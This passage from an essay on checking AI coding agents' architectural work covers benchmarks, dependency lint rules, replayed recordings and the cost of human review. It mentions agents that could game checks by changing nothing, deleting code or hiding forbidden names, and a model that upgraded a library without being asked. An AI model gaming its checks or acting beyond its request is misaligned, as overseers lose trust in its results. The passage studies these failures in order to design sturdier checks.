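A team could test candidate designs on later tasks before committing to one. The shop's owner might list three likely changes, such as a second provider, partial refunds and gift cards, and have agents try each one on copies of two designs. Five runs of each combination would make 30 runs, which would cost about $45 at the $1.51 per step that GPT-5.5 averaged in SlopCodeBench, though probably much more with a real shop's code. The agent that writes the designs shouldn't see the list, because it could prepare for those three changes and neglect others. The result also depends on how well the owner predicts which changes the shop will need.

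### Projects that adopted Cursor

Benchmarks compress years of development into a few hours. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) studied real open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor's coding tool. According to Pinna and colleagues' summary, the gain in speed came mostly in the first two months and then disappeared, while the added complexity and static-analysis warnings remained.

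He and colleagues estimate that adopting Cursor made code 9% more complex than code in comparable projects without it. They found no significant direct effect on warnings after allowing for other changes, such as code growth. According to their model, complexity would have to triple, or warnings increase fivefold, to cancel the whole gain in speed.

A 9% increase is far short of that, so on its own it can't explain why the gain disappeared. Larger codebases also had more complexity and warnings, and the amount of extra code people wrote with Cursor may have mattered more than its quality. Each project's developers chose whether to adopt the tool, so other differences between the projects could also have contributed. Still, someone who measured only the first month would have missed most of the drawbacks while seeing the benefit.

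### Rules for structure and recordings of behaviour

Parts of an architectural change are easy to check once someone has chosen the design. For example, a dependency rule is a lint rule that limits which parts of a program may use which others. In the shop's code, it could forbid files outside the payments folder from importing the card company's library or mentioning the payments table. A program can check this in seconds and point to each violation.

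The rule would catch the checkout page if it still contacted the card company directly, but it would accept a payment module whose only function, "run_query", passes on any database command. The other files could then hide the forbidden names in text they assemble, so the shop would depend on the payments table as much as before. As with lint warnings, the agent must also be unable to edit the rules or add exceptions.

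Differential testing can check that the split hasn't changed what the shop does. The shop could record its responses to a few thousand orders and refunds, using a test version of the card company's system, then replay the same requests after the split and compare the responses. These recordings avoid much of the trouble with unit tests, because they don't refer to functions that the agent may move or rename.

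Multi-step SWE checks its migration tasks by replaying recorded behaviour from the original program. In one task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded the Guice library without being asked. This changed how the application handled two web requests, so the grader marked the step as failed. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed the upgrade.

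An agent can pass the check against the recordings by changing nothing, and it can pass the dependency rule by deleting the payment code. Using both checks makes them much harder to get around, as Regehr found with separate checks for soundness and precision. But neither covers behaviour that the old shop never had. If the payment module becomes a separate program, it may charge a card and then lose its connection before replying. The checkout page tries again, and the customer pays twice. The old recordings contain no such failure because the two parts used to run in the same program.

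### Grading what a maintainer would merge

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to turn a maintainer's judgement into a repeatable check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and decided which faults would block a merge. A solution with any blocking fault scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which of the remaining criteria it meets and their weights.

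Programs do as much of the checking as possible. They run the project's tests and linters, limit which files and how many lines the agent may change, and run the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. A language model adapts the benchmark's tests to the agent's function names, so a good solution can pass even if its names differ from those in the original tests. Another model grades qualities such as readability and whether the code follows the project's design.

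One task asked for a function, LOG_WARNING, to print every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and the old printing method for the rest. The output was the same, so no test of the program's behaviour would have caught this. But if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, each of these warnings would be split between the file and the screen. The maintainer had foreseen such a change and made the mixed version a blocking fault.

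This is about as close as an automated check gets to judging a design by how it holds up later. But the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, which would cost at least $3,600 at the $90 an hour used earlier. A benchmark can spread that cost over every model it tests, while a shop splits out its payment module only once. For a single change like that, it would be cheaper to have the maintainer read the result.

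Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) moves closer to architectural work. Its reference solutions change an average of 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria than those in version 1.0. Some criteria test thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it in a related place the request didn't mention. At its release in October 2026, the best score was 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. The score gives partial credit for quality, so it isn't the percentage of solutions a maintainer would merge.

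The benchmark also suggests that human review can miss problems. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition's checks frequently found subtle problems in those merged changes. In one case, an agent found a security hole in code that a project had already accepted.

### When people struggle to review it too

If maintainers miss such things, human review may seem a poor reason to keep the loop open. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It found that 55% had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Most (69%) said line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' output, and 65% had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

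The developers were volunteers, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and they gave impressions rather than measurements. But their answers agree with Spotify's concern about reviewing thousands of components, and there is little reason to think people are good at reading a 40-file change.

Such changes are still worth reviewing. Suppose a bad payment module would take three weeks of an engineer's time to undo, or $10,800 at $90 an hour. A reviewer spends four hours on the change, which costs $360, and catches only 30% of bad designs. The review saves money on average if more than 11% of the designs are bad. The same review would almost never be worth the money for a lint fix that anyone can undo in two minutes.

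The reviewer could also read a one-page design instead of the code. The agent would write it before starting, listing the module's functions, the data the module will own and the files that will have to change. Reading the page takes perhaps 20 minutes and costs $30, and rejecting the design then wastes almost no work. With the same 30% chance of catching a bad design, reading the page saves money on average if more than about 1% of designs are bad.

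A person has to read the agent's plan and be willing to reject it, because having the agent write one isn't enough. In SlopCodeBench, telling GPT-5.5 to plan first lowered its erosion but also cut the share of steps at which it passed every test from 14.8% to 8.2%. Wu and colleagues found that developers already keep closer control at the planning stage, with 34% giving agents a high degree of autonomy in planning, compared with 53% in testing.

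Once the owner has approved the module's functions, the agent can move the 40 files one at a time. After each move, the recordings and the dependency rule can check the result, and a mistake is still easy to undo.
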